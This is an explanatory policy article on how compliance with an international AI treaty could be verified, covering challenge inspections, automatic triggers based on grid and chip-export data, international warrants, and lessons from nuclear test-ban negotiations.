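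An accusation can harm the state that makes it. The state may have to reveal how it learned about the site, which could expose a spy or show how good its satellites are. If the inspectors find only a cold-storage warehouse, the accuser looks foolish and its next accusation is less believable. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. The main suspects in an AI agreement would be great powers, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states have historically avoided formal challenges when a great power backs the suspected violator.

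The right may still deter some cheating even if no one uses it, because a government can't be sure that its rivals won't issue a challenge. But after nearly 30 years without one, a government might reasonably guess that they won't.

### The Uppsala proposal for automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues published their proposal in June 2026 through the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties and suggest a new international organisation with three layers:

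1. A global network continuously monitors power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with data that operators volunteer.
2. Inspectors visit the most important sites regularly, and other sites after an anomaly or a request from a member.
3. Some anomalies in computing trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no state has to accuse another.

Scher has a different way around the problem. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants.

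| How an inspection starts | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge by a state | Any member | States rarely want to accuse each other |
| International warrant | A judge the host has accepted | Someone still has to bring evidence |
| Automatic trigger | A rule that members agreed beforehand | False alarms, and missing data |

An automatic trigger would remove much of the political difficulty of requesting a visit. Visits would also be less insulting, because countries would expect some false alarms. But members would have to agree on how sensitive the trigger should be, and in the example above the choice is between 35 visits and 3,000. No one would report data from a hidden data centre, so for undeclared sites the trigger would depend mainly on grid and export records, which the suspected government may control. A government that has decided to break the agreement can also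 refuse to admit inspectors, but the refusal would be public, and other members could agree beforehand to treat it as a violation.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty among more than two countries should forbid interference with another country's satellites and similar surveillance. This would be new, since all ten clauses in the database that forbid such interference are in treaties between two countries, as are all seven bans on concealment. The organisation would also need to pay its staff well. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

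### How much doubt is acceptable?

No combination of these methods can rule out a hidden site, so governments have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground tests.

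Under the same quotas for AI, visiting the 35 buildings in the example would take five years at seven inspections a year, and almost twelve years at three. A secret project could finish long before then. Daley points out that if inspectors find a training run after someone has finished and copied the model, other countries learn about it without having had any warning.

More inspections would shorten the search but increase the risk of spying. Daley worries most that better detection technology adds to that risk, because the same analysis that finds a hidden cluster can reveal how fast a country could expand its computing or which sites do military work. Governments may then share less data, which creates more doubt and leads rivals to demand more access. Opponents of an agreement can also use any remaining doubt to argue that nobody can verify it.

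Daley recommends that the two countries test detection methods together before they negotiate a limit, using agreed assumptions about how a cheat might behave. They could publish the error rates and keep the details of evasion secret. Nuclear experts did something similar for two decades before their methods became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty. An AI version would have to produce results much faster. It could start with the false-alarm rate of satellite searches, which the two countries could measure on their own known buildings without revealing anything about their chips.
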